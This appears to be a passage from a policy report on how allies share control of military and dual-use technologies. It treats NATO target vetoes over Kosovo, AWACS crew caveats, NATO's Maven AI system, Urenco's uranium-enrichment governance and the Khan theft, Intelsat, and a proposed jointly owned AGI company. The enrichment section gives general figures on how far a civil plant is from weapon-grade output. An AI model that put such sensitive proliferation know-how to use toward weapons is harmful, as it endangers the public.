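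The bombing of bridges followed a similar course. One senior commander told GAO that he would have immediately destroyed the bridges across the Danube and five or six headquarters in downtown Belgrade. Some allies worried about punishing civilians, paying to rebuild the country afterwards, and losing public support at home. NATO hit its first Danube bridge at Novi Sad, Serbia's second city, on the ninth day of the campaign, and brought down the last one there on 21 April.

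French President Jacques Chirac opposed using high explosives on Belgrade's electrical grid because the damage would last. According to Lambeth, American planners worked with French officers to find something he could accept, and settled on a bomb that short-circuits power lines by scattering carbon-graphite threads over them. On 3 May American aircraft dropped these bombs on five transformer yards and cut off electricity to 70% of the country. Workers cleared enough of the threads to restart the equipment within 15 hours, and needed only four hours after a second attack on 8 May.

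Chirac and the Americans could not agree on the target, but he accepted a method whose effects were temporary. That agreement lasted three weeks, until NATO began three nights of heavier attacks on 24 May. The attacks severely damaged the grid and cut power to 80% of Serbia, leaving millions of people without electricity or running water.

### How approval loosened

NATO's leaders met in Washington on 23–25 April for the alliance's fiftieth anniversary, a month into a war that most of them had expected to be over by then. Television showed expelled Kosovars every day. The leaders agreed that they would not lose, whatever it took, and became more willing to approve attacks on factories, refineries and other infrastructure. NATO's file of possible targets grew from 169 before the war to more than 976 by its end, though each target still needed approval.

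Later in the war, governments also let the commanding general approve some targets by himself. GAO reports that he could attack mobile targets, and fixed military targets if the strike was likely to cause fewer than 20 civilian casualties. Instead of judging each of these fixed targets themselves, the allies now set a casualty limit and trusted the operator to estimate whether a strike would stay below it.

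By Lambeth's figures, allied crews flew 38,004 sorties (one sortie is one flight by one aircraft), including 10,484 strike missions. They attacked 421 fixed targets and were thought to have destroyed about a third of them. The United States supplied roughly 70% of the aircraft and 83% of the bombs and missiles, not counting Tomahawk cruise missiles. No ally could have replaced that contribution, so the United States had a much stronger veto in practice than it had formally.

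### The American missions outside NATO

The United States also flew missions that most of its allies knew little about. US European Command, Clark's American headquarters, assigned targets to stealth aircraft (the B-2 and F-117) and cruise missiles. NATO's air operations centre at Vicenza in Italy kept separate teams for the American and NATO missions, each with its own daily orders. The Pentagon withheld the details of hundreds of the American sorties from the allies.

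It did so to protect secret technology and prevent leaks. The fear of leaks had some basis, since Clark said after the war that at least one ally had passed targeting information to Yugoslavia. But Admiral James Ellis, who commanded the American task force, found poor security on the American side too.

Because of the separation, American planes sometimes appeared without warning on the screens of NATO's radar aircraft, and the air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, had to keep asking allied leaders to trust him about what the American planes would be doing. The separation also weakened the allies' vetoes. Lambeth says that targets in the American stream escaped outside review unless they were politically important or near civilians, and the Americans were the ones who knew which targets met either condition.

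On 7 May a B-2 dropped three satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing several people and sending 26 to hospital. The CIA had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency as a target. It had the right street address but picked the wrong building on its imagery, and its map did not show that the embassy had moved there in 1996. A CIA analyst and some European Command staff raised doubts, but nobody passed them on to senior officers before the strike.

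An allied review might not have caught the mistake, since the reviewers would probably have received the same wrong location. It would have helped only if it had reached someone who knew Belgrade. NATO officials seem to have reached the same conclusion, because they later required people with first-hand knowledge of a target to check it. All the allies shared the consequences, which shows that a partner can suffer from the operator's error even if it had no part in choosing the target. The bombing disrupted efforts to negotiate an end to the war, and political leaders halted attacks on Belgrade for two weeks.

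### Did the vetoes prolong the war?

Many American officers thought the allies' political concerns had prolonged the war. Some senior officials told GAO that it lasted two to three times longer than it would have without those concerns, and one estimated that a more decisive campaign would have taken a few weeks. They argued that gradual bombing gave Yugoslav forces time to adapt and may have led Milosevic to underestimate NATO. Some also believed it caused more damage overall, because pilots spent weeks on targets of little value. Planners at Vicenza said they submitted several targets at an oil refinery but received approval for only some, so they could not put the whole refinery out of action.

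These estimates come from people who favored a plan that nobody tried. Other things also slowed the war. Bad weather cancelled or spoiled more than half the planned bombing sorties on 20 of the first 35 days. The United States and its allies had mistakenly prepared for only a few days of bombing, and NATO had no smoothly running system for developing targets until late April. President Clinton had also said on the first night that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, which let Yugoslav units scatter and hide their tanks.

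The American commanders also disagreed with each other. Clark wanted to concentrate on Yugoslav troops in Kosovo, while Short thought this wasted bombs and wanted to hit Belgrade. When Short called a police headquarters there the jewel in the crown, Clark, who outranked him, replied that his own jewel was the B-52s flying over Kosovo. Even without allied vetoes, the air war would not have followed Short's plan.

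The case for the vetoes is that NATO might not have gone to war without them, even if they prolonged it. Some senior American officials told GAO they doubted that the campaign would have begun if some allies had expected it to last almost three months. Part of one member's governing coalition threatened to leave if NATO used ground forces. Washington was also divided, and on 28 April a resolution authorising the air war failed in the House of Representatives on a tie, 213 to 213.

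Cohen and Shelton (2000), the US defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited the victory to the alliance's cohesion. A US Air University paper by Lamb opens by listing NATO's survival as an alliance among the campaign's most notable accomplishments. Lambeth harshly criticises war by committee but still calls Clark's success in keeping the support of the other 18 governments an immense achievement.

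The vetoes probably lengthened the war, though by less than the officers claimed, since weather and poor preparation would have caused weeks of delay anyway. How much the vetoes helped unity is harder to measure. Few governments needed to see individual targets to stay in the campaign, which suggests that most cared about the general limits and likely length of the war. A wider review of targets would have added delay and done little for unity.

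### Radar aircraft with mixed crews

The radar aircraft that the American jets surprised belong to NATO itself. Known as AWACS (airborne warning and control system), they are converted Boeing 707s, each with a rotating radar dome on top that can track aircraft hundreds of kilometres away. Specialists on board monitor the radar and direct fighters, but the planes carry no weapons. A group of NATO members owns and pays for the fleet, whose main base is at Geilenkirchen in western Germany. Each crew usually includes several nationalities.

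As with the ships planned for the Multilateral Force, no single member can withdraw an AWACS aircraft for its own use, but each can order its own personnel off the aircraft.

Germany has done this, partly because its parliament decides on military operations. In 1994 the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends soldiers into an armed operation. It remained unclear whether this applied to soldiers serving on an unarmed radar plane. In early 2003, after NATO had settled its quarrel over planning for Turkey's defence, AWACS aircraft with Germans among their crews patrolled Turkish airspace while the United States prepared to invade Iraq. The government did not ask the Bundestag for consent, arguing that this was routine surveillance of an ally's airspace. The Free Democrats, then in opposition,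 took the government to court.

The court refused to stop the flights at the time, but on 7 May 2008 it ruled that the government should have asked parliament for consent. Parliament must consent when there are concrete grounds to expect that German soldiers will be drawn into fighting. This applies even if the soldiers are unarmed, because someone who supplies the information that guides an armed operation is taking part in it. The judgment came five years too late to affect the flights over Turkey, but both the government and NATO now knew that German crews would need parliament's consent for similar missions.

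### Germany leaves the crews over Libya

The issue arose again in March 2011, when the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya and Germany abstained. Germany did not use its veto in NATO to block the operation, but it would not take part. Germans on AWACS crews directing aircraft over Libya would have needed a Bundestag mandate, which the government did not intend to seek. It withdrew its warships in the Mediterranean from NATO command and took several dozen Germans off the AWACS crews there.

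When a country keeps its national squadron out of an operation, it withdraws only its own aircraft and the other squadrons can fly as before, but withdrawing its people from mixed crews leaves gaps on aircraft that all the partners own. The damage depends less on how many people leave than on whether anyone else has their skills. Germans made up about a third of the AWACS force. Suppose that three crews of 15 include 15 Germans between them. If the remaining 30 people can do one another's jobs, they can form two full crews, and the fleet flies a third less or its people work longer hours. If the 15 Germans include all the pilots, none of the aircraft can fly.

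NATO had enough other personnel to keep the AWACS flying over Libya until the operation ended in October. Germany withdrew only its own soldiers and did not try to close the base at Geilenkirchen. It also offset part of the loss within days, when the Bundestag approved up to 300 personnel for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, relieving allies who were now needed for Libya.

Other allies used caveats in the same war. The Netherlands sent fighters to patrol Libyan airspace but did not let them bomb ground targets. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, complained that June that every member had voted for the mission, but fewer than half were taking part and fewer than a third were willing to join the strikes. He was treating a vote for an operation as a promise to join it. If NATO had enforced such a promise, Germany would have had a strong reason to vote no, and the operation might not have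 gone ahead under NATO.

Mixed crews do make a caveat more disruptive, but an operator can prepare by training people from several countries for each job. This costs more and leaves some of them idle in ordinary times. It also reduces the influence of a partner that might leave, since an operator that can easily replace German crew members has less reason to worry about objections from the Bundestag.

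NATO is now replacing its radar aircraft. *Assessing Ankara* (Gisclon, 2026) reports that NATO announced the purchase of ten GlobalEye surveillance aircraft from Saab, a Swedish company, at the Ankara summit in July 2026. The purchase makes the fleet less dependent on Boeing, an American manufacturer, but German crew members will still need parliamentary consent.

### Bases for the war with Iran

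The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 again raised the question of access to allies' bases. Some allies balked at letting American forces attack Iran from their territory, according to *What to know about NATO's summit in Turkey* (Cook, 2026). President Trump singled out Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain for criticism, but he was also angry that allies had been reluctant to get involved in the war at all, so his list doesn't reliably show which countries refused what.

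NATO took no active part, and it has no general agreement with the United States on the use of bases and airspace, though some members have their own agreements. Each government therefore decided for itself whether to grant access. A host that refuses access for one war could still lose some of the American troops it relies on for its own defence. Cook quotes Trump as saying of the allies, "I just want loyalty," and shortly before the summit the Pentagon announced a six-month review of its forces in Europe, which will consider, among other things, whether the United States has full access to bases and airspace.

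### The Maven Smart System

In March 2025 NATO bought an AI system for the headquarters that Clark once ran. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan operations and find targets. NATO's communications agency, which also uses OpenAI's models for cyber defence, arranged the purchase. Palantir was under contract six months after NATO defined what it needed, which is very fast for the alliance.

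NATO announced the deal without giving a price or describing any right for a member to restrict how the command uses the system. As in 1999, members can refuse to approve an operation, withhold their aircraft and pilots, or decline to share their intelligence. None of these powers lets a government object to a particular use of the software, such as drawing up a list of targets in a city. A member whose intelligence goes into the system may also find it hard to tell which targets that intelligence helped to produce.

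Speed could strain the allies' control more than the missing right does. In 1999 a shortage of prepared targets held the commander back almost as much as the governments did, and a sensitive target could wait two weeks for approval. If software supplied hundreds of plausible targets a day, three governments could not examine each one. They would have to accept a long queue or, as they did late in the Kosovo war, set a threshold for estimated civilian casualties and let the commander apply it. That estimate would then matter more than any vote, and it might come from the same system that proposed the target.

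## Urenco: uranium enrichment run as a company by three states

Britain, Germany and the Netherlands share a nuclear technology through their company, Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations. The technology runs every day, mainly for paying customers, whereas NATO's governments argued over the limits of particular wars, or of a nuclear war that never happened. A committee of the three governments supervises Urenco, and each government can veto exports to the rest of the world.

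### From reactor fuel to weapon material

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and all uranium bombs depend on. Enrichment raises that share. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas in a cylinder at very high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so a plant connects thousands of them in cascades, where each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

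Most power reactors need fuel with 3.5–5% uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90%. By the industry's standard measure, reaching 4% takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, because most of the unwanted atoms are removed early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 825 of the others to reach 4%, and only about 167 more to reach 90%. These counts ignore the uranium-235 that real plants lose in the waste. A plant that fuels one large reactor could make enough weapon-grade uranium for about 20 bombs a year if its owner rearranged the cascades.

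### The Treaty of Almelo

In the late 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges to enrich uranium, and of the three only Britain had nuclear weapons. On 4 March 1970 they signed a treaty at Almelo, in the Netherlands, to develop the process together. Under the treaty, published in full in the UK Government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), each government, or the companies it chose, could take an equal share in joint enterprises that would build and run the plants. No government could exploit the process commercially in any other way. Three national firms first worked as partners, and in 1993 they merged into Urenco Ltd, an English company.

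Above the company is the Joint Committee, on which each government has one vote, whatever its investment. The committee decides everything unanimously, including:

- exports of equipment and materials outside the three countries
- transfers and licences of the technology outside them
- the sites of major plants
- changes to the make-up of the joint enterprises
- nuclear inspections and the rules on secrecy

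The committee can also give the company binding directives. One government can therefore block an export by itself, but it needs the other two to agree before it can make the company do something new.

Urenco runs the plants and signs the contracts. The Dutch finance minister told parliament how the work is divided in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020). The company's board has an independent chairman, two executives and six other directors, two chosen by each shareholder, and it decides by majority. The Joint Committee usually meets twice a year and never meets jointly with the shareholders. The Dutch finance ministry manages the state's shares, while the economic and foreign ministries handle the committee, so the officials who want a good dividend don't vote on exports.

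The weapons ban requires all three governments to ensure that nothing from the partnership helps a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and that the joint enterprises do not produce weapon-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. It does not mention submarine fuel, and it does not clearly stop Britain from using the technology for military purposes in a plant of its own.

If governments disagree about the treaty's meaning, they try to settle it in the committee and then directly with each other. If that fails, any of them can ask for arbitration, but another can block it by objecting on security grounds. A government can leave on a year's notice, but the weapons ban, inspections and secrecy rules still bind it until the parties agree on replacements. This matters because all three countries have plants on their own soil, so a government that left would still have the machines and people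 to run one.

### Fuel for Brazil

The export veto had its first serious test in the 1970s. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil several power reactors, along with technology for enriching uranium and for reprocessing used fuel to separate plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Urenco was to supply enriched uranium for the first of these reactors.

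Britain and West Germany were willing to approve the export. The Dutch parliament wanted firm guarantees that any plutonium produced from Urenco's fuel would be stored under international control. Exports required unanimity, so the Dutch government could have stopped the sale. But the company would then have lost a large order when it wanted to expand, and the other two governments would have had a reason to build new plants on their own territory instead of at Almelo.

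In 1978 the Dutch government accepted a compromise in which Brazil would place the plutonium under an international storage system, or under a special arrangement if no such system existed by the time it began reprocessing. Many Dutch MPs thought this too weak, since Urenco would be delivering fuel before anyone had written the rules. Brazil's programme then shrank. The first of the German-designed reactors did not start until 2000, and Brazil never built an industrial reprocessing plant, so the rules were never needed.

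The Netherlands used its veto to win a condition that its partners had not asked for, though the condition's value remained unknown. The veto also took effect at an earlier stage than most of the powers in NATO's arrangements. The three governments argued for years before any fuel left the plant, and the delay endangered nobody.

### The theft from the Dutch subcontractor

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, damaged the partnership's purpose far more than any sale it debated. In 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that subcontracted for the Dutch centrifuge company. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo, helping to translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. The people around him needed a translator, although his security clearance did not cover these documents.

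Colleagues became suspicious of Khan's questions and notes, and in October 1975 FDO moved him away from centrifuge work. In December he went to Pakistan on leave and stayed. He knew two centrifuge designs and which companies made the parts. Pakistan used this knowledge to build an enrichment plant, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco* reports that American and Israeli forces bombed Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow again in March 2026.

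The Treaty of Almelo had detailed rules on secrets. The three governments agreed on a common classification system and minimum standards of protection. A visitor to a restricted site needed clearance from his own state and written accreditation sent in advance. A government that received a secret document could not lower its classification without the consent of the government that supplied it.

Each government nevertheless enforced these security rules on its own territory. The advanced design came from West Germany, but its protection depended on how carefully a Dutch company checked A. Q. Khan, an employee of a Dutch subcontractor. The treaty also gave the state where a leak occurred sole power to investigate and prosecute it. For a leak in the Netherlands, West Germany and Britain had only the right to be told promptly and to submit information. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in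 his absence of trying to obtain classified information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

Ruud Lubbers, Dutch economics minister at the time and later prime minister, claimed in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could keep watching him. If Lubbers was right, some officials knew enough to stop Khan but chose to wait, which would make the theft a failure of judgement as well as of security.

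Germany also had a leak. In 1999 a German court convicted Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge contractor, of passing designs to Iraq. When three countries share a secret and each subcontracts part of the work, the number of people who could reveal it grows much faster than the number of governments. Requiring a unanimous vote on exports does not stop an employee from passing on what he knows.

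### Sealed centrifuges in France and the United States

Urenco's governments later found a way to supply centrifuges without revealing the designs to the customer. The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), owned equally by Urenco and the French nuclear company Orano, makes the centrifuges and delivers them as sealed units ("black box" supply), which its own staff install. The customer connects the pipes and electricity, feeds in the uranium gas and collects the enriched product, but is not allowed to see how the machine works inside. This is practical because a modern centrifuge can spin for decades without maintenance, so nobody has to open it.

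A series of agreements extended the centrifuge technology to other countries. The Washington Agreement of 1992 set the terms for a plant in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), the United States adopted it as an executive agreement, without asking the Senate to ratify it. Urenco's American plant opened in New Mexico in 2010. The Treaty of Cardiff, in force since July 2006, brought France into the joint control of the technology and let Areva, now called Orano, use the centrifuges. The Treaty of Paris (2011) let the four European states use the technology in the United States. All of these agreements restrict who may learn the technology. France, which has nuclear weapons, also promised that plants in France that used these centrifuges would not produce weapon-grade uranium for bombs.

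A sealed centrifuge and hosted access to an AI model both let a customer use a technology without learning how to reproduce it, but hosted access is easier to cut off and monitor. Orano physically possesses its centrifuges, so they would keep spinning even if ETC or another government objected to how it was using them. The objector could refuse to supply more machines, but that would take years to do harm. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off two hosted models for every customer within hours. A model's operator can also see what customers ask it to do, whereas a centrifuge maker cannot tell from a distance how far a customer is enriching uranium, so inspectors have to visit the plant and measure it. The closest AI equivalent to a sealed centrifuge would be a model running in a partner's own data centre on hardware that hid the weights. The weights would need better protection than the Dutch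 subcontractor gave the centrifuge drawings, because a thief with usable weights needs only computers, while Pakistan needed years and many foreign suppliers to turn drawings into working centrifuges.

### The profit motive and the attempts to sell

Running enrichment as a business gave the partners a reason to stay together. Each country's shareholders, which in Germany were private companies, received a third of the profits. All three countries also had a reliable supply of fuel, since the treaty requires the joint enterprises to do their best to meet orders from customers in those countries. But the profit motive gave the company a reason to look for customers whom parliaments might dislike.

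In January 2020, Dutch MPs complained about an enrichment contract that Urenco and its three European subsidiaries had made with Tradewill, which belongs to the Russian state nuclear group Rosatom. Urenco was sending Russia depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment, which contains little uranium-235. Urenco described it as a raw material that Russia could enrich again, but the MPs suspected that Russia was just taking the waste. They also asked why a company partly owned by the Dutch state was doing business with a country under European sanctions.

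The finance minister replied that shareholders do not normally see a company's contracts, and that the terms were commercially confidential. He said that the company was bound by the Joint Committee's rules and that each export needed a separate licence. Such a licence requires what a Tweede Kamer paper calls a "Government-to-Government Assurance" that the material will have a civil use. When MPs asked whether the Netherlands had used its veto, he said that the committee's discussions and votes were secret. There are good reasons for the secrecy, but it prevents Dutch voters from finding out whether their government tried to stop a shipment.

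Britain raised the idea of selling the company in the Joint Committee in March 2007. The Dutch and German governments said they preferred to keep the existing owners because they were not convinced that a sale could fully protect against proliferation. Britain announced the plan again in October 2009 without first consulting the Netherlands. Maria van der Hoeven, the Dutch economics minister, promised to veto any sale that did not protect the public interest (Jansen and Van der Hoeven, 2009, *Vragen van het lid Jansen (SP) aan de minister van Economische Zaken*). Britain did not go through with the sale.

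By 2013 the Dutch government had changed its mind, and in May it announced that it would sell its shares in Urenco. Germany had decided to give up nuclear power, and RWE and E.ON, the two utilities that held the German third, were considering a sale. Britain had said in April that it wanted to sell too. Britain and the Netherlands together held two thirds of the shares, and the Dutch did not want to become a minority among private owners. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013) made the sale conditional on effective protection for non-proliferation, nuclear safety and security of supply.

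The three governments spent more than three years working out a Dutch law to provide that protection, and reached agreement in 2016. On 13 October that year, RWE and E.ON rejected the plan because it did not allow them to list their shares on a stock exchange. Their rejection ended the sale, although neither company had a seat on the Joint Committee. The governments could have vetoed a buyer, but they could not make the existing owners accept a new structure.

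S&P Global Ratings' *Urenco Ltd* (2026) reports that ownership was unchanged in June 2026, with the British and Dutch governments holding a third each and RWE and E.ON sharing the remaining third. The company is worth more to its owners than when they tried to sell their stakes. It earned €2.09 billion in 2025, and Urenco's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026) reports an order book of €27.3 billion, up 28% in six months, although revenue for the half-year fell.

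### Tritium for American warheads

American warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of the explosion. Half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so the United States has to keep making more. It does so in a civilian power reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee. Operators place rods containing lithium among the uranium fuel, and neutrons from the fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium while the reactor generates electricity.

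Urenco had a contract to supply enrichment for the Watts Bar reactor. The Washington Agreement limits Urenco's uranium to peaceful, non-explosive purposes, and people disagreed about whether that ruled out fuel for making tritium. Some argued that the uranium only heats water and never enters a weapon. Opponents replied that its neutrons make tritium, a component of every American warhead, so the fuel serves the weapons programme even if none of it leaves the reactor.

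Urenco took the first view around 2014, according to questions from Dutch MPs. The MPs also quoted a Physics Today article reporting that Urenco's partner governments saw nothing in the agreement to prevent this use. The European governments therefore seem to have had an argument for blocking it and decided not to make that argument.

The United States refused the fuel instead. The Department of Energy's *Tritium and Enriched Uranium Management Plan Through 2060* (2015) requires that all uranium in fuel used for tritium be free of any promise to another country that it will be used peacefully. Officials told GAO that using bought uranium for military purposes would set a precedent for other countries. A 1998 review by several American agencies had also recommended keeping civilian and military material separate.

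This policy has been hard to maintain. The last American-owned company able to supply suitable fuel stopped enriching in May 2013, which left Urenco's plant as the only one running in the country. The Department of Energy had expected its stock of suitable fuel to run out by 2027. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2018) reported that the government could make it last until about 2038–2041, partly by diluting highly enriched uranium. The United States could apply a stricter limit than its suppliers asked for because it had old weapon material to draw on. A customer without that material might have accepted the suppliers' more generous reading of the agreement.

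### British submarines

Britain has depended on the United States for submarine fuel since the 1960s, but the United States no longer makes highly enriched uranium. That dependence appears to be why the British government asked Urenco to help rebuild Britain's ability to make reactor fuel for defence, a request the company announced on 29 June 2026. British submarine reactors use weapon-grade uranium, so a company that three states founded for civil enrichment may now help one of them produce it.

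The treaty does not clearly forbid this. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains that the ban on weapon-grade uranium covers material for bombs, not naval fuel. The panel thinks Urenco's partners would be unlikely to accept military production inside the company's plant at Capenhurst in England. It expects Britain to build a separate plant with ETC's centrifuges, outside the company and its system of inspections.

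The Dutch foreign minister went further than saying the treaty allowed it. Berendsen (2026), in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, told parliament that when the company began, Britain had reserved the right to use Urenco's technology for national defence, and that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. On that reading, the Netherlands cannot veto the request. But the panel could not establish whether the reservation was ever put in writing. Opponents can also point to Article IV of the treaty, under which a government may use information from its partners only for the joint work, "except as may otherwise be agreed". A written reservation would probably answer that objection.

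The panel argues that the Netherlands, Germany or France could still block the project by telling its representatives at ETC to vote against supplying the centrifuges. This seems right for France, because the French state controls Orano, which owns half of ETC. But France already gets fuel for its naval reactors from a plant with the same centrifuges, so it has little reason to object. The Dutch government appoints only two of Urenco's nine directors, and the German government appoints none, because RWE and E.ON hold the German shares.

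Germany's best chance of a veto is therefore the Joint Committee. Mareike Hermeier, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, argues that the committee's unanimity rule gives Germany a veto. But the rule applies only to decisions the committee is entitled to make, and its power over exports does not cover centrifuges supplied to Britain, because Britain is a member. The committee's power to approve the sites of major plants might apply if Urenco built the plant as part of the joint work, which would give Britain another reason to build it separately.

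By August, the German government had told Hermeier only that Britain did not plan to use uranium enriched in Germany. This works like a caveat on German material, but it does not cover German knowledge. Urenco's research company is based in Gronau, Germany, and neither the government nor Urenco would tell taz whether that company would contribute to the British programme. The state ministry that oversees the Gronau enrichment plant said it did not know, and that its nuclear supervision did not cover the research company.

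## Intelsat and the proposals for a jointly owned AGI company

Intelsat, a satellite company that a group of states founded in 1964, gave the United States most of the votes but required it to get some support from allies for important decisions. Urenco's three governments, by contrast, have equal votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests that a company like Intelsat could build advanced AI.

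### How Intelsat began

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a worldwide network of communications satellites, a technology in which the United States was ahead. Without government action, AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, would probably have built a private network. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government wanted to reach those countries to keep them from turning communist. It preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

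In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, though the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Washington had not consulted the other countries before committing itself. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. It kept the talks away from the United Nations, where it expected poorer countries to demand one vote each.

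The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Intelsat would own the satellites, and Comsat, an American company, would manage them and hold the American share, which was the largest. Comsat hired other companies by competitive tender to develop the technology. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

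### Votes in proportion to telephone calls

Each member's share of the investment and the votes depended on how much it expected to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. New members reduced everyone's share, but together they could hold no more than 17%, and the agreement guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. (Reducing 60.1% by 17% gives slightly less than half, so one of the published figures is probably imprecise.)

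Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the vote on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members were deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. At the original shares, the Europeans could therefore delay a launch for 60 days, but could stop it only if Canada, Japan or Australia joined them.

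Members made most decisions unanimously. This may mean the Americans took their partners' views seriously, or that the partners rarely forced a vote they would lose.

### What the partners gained and resented

Members received satellite service and a return on their capital, and could own and run the ground stations on their territory. They also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, which the Europeans particularly wanted. A member's companies could win contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if they were competitive on price and quality.

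The changes that members obtained when they renegotiated the agreement suggest they had disliked that an American company ran the system, that the United States had a permanent majority, and that members could not set up regional satellite systems of their own. From 1965, a presidential directive also prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. Ariane, the joint European rocket, did not fly until 1979, so Europeans had few other ways to launch such satellites.

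The United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate the Intelsat agreement. Both sides expected Europe to catch up technically and gain bargaining power, so the United States offered Europe a better deal in the future in return for control at the start. It wanted to choose the type of satellite and cared less about what happened afterwards.

Negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Comsat had to hand management over to Intelsat itself by 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate systems, and in 1974 France and Germany launched a regional satellite, Symphonie, on an American rocket.

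Intelsat kept its near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, then lost it to regional systems, American competitors and fibre-optic cables. It had to cut prices for rich countries to keep their business, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut prices for poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States had less political reason to support this arrangement. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

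### A company to build AGI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, wants governments to consider the early Intelsat as a model for developing *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Its 2025 report defines AGI as one or more AI models that perform as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a system that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, and do it more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

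The 2026 paper, which Forethought published as work in progress, includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its author tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives but worries about slow decisions and concentrated power. The treaty would have nine founding members: the United States and its four Five Eyes partners, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry.

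Other countries could join later, and the plan encourages China to do so. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, though Taiwan could still invest.

The company's equity would be divided as follows:

| Holder | Equity | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | Apparently only for members |
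| Later buyers, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Only for countries |

The eight other founders would have less than 2% each on average, and each would invest in proportion to its share. The company would contract one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those developers would otherwise attempt.

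Members would also have to restrict training outside the project. The draft treaty requires permission for any training run that uses more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a threshold the company could change. Inspectors would check that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research, because AI that improves AI could speed up progress dramatically and eventually produce *superintelligence*, meaning systems far more capable than people. Forethought wants the project to be far enough ahead of its competitors that it could slow down, or stop for a few months, at dangerous moments, which a developer with a close rival might not dare to do.

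A non-member that accepted the training limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". It would receive cheap but restricted hosted access, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would exclude other non-members from trade in AI and in products made with it.

### Why the United States might agree

In the 1960s the United States chose to share its satellites under little pressure. It could have built the network alone, but it wanted the prestige of a joint project and needed ground stations abroad. The proposed AGI company would require a larger sacrifice, because the United States would have to restrict American companies that already lead the field.

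Forethought gives several reasons why the United States might accept. Allies would share the cost, and Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Allies could also supply researchers who might refuse to work on a purely American project, and guarantee American access to advanced chips. The United States would also have most of the votes in a company with no legal competitor.

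Allies could also threaten to withhold their contributions. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Allies might stop exports to the United States, sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. According to the paper, such threats are far from current politics, but governments might behave very differently if they thought AGI was near and feared losing all influence.

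These threats look weak for now. South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and a chip boycott would hurt the companies that carried it out. The strongest leverage would also lie outside the founding group, since Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips the project would need most. Cost-sharing gives Washington a more ordinary reason to agree, but American companies have so far raised enormous sums without help from allied governments.

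The other founders have a simpler reason to join. If the alternative is an AGI that the United States controls alone, even a 2% share and an occasional veto would be an improvement. This argument would be weaker for a country that had a realistic chance of building a competitive system with others.

### How much power a vote gives

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose country L has 52% of the votes and countries X, Y and Z have 16% each.

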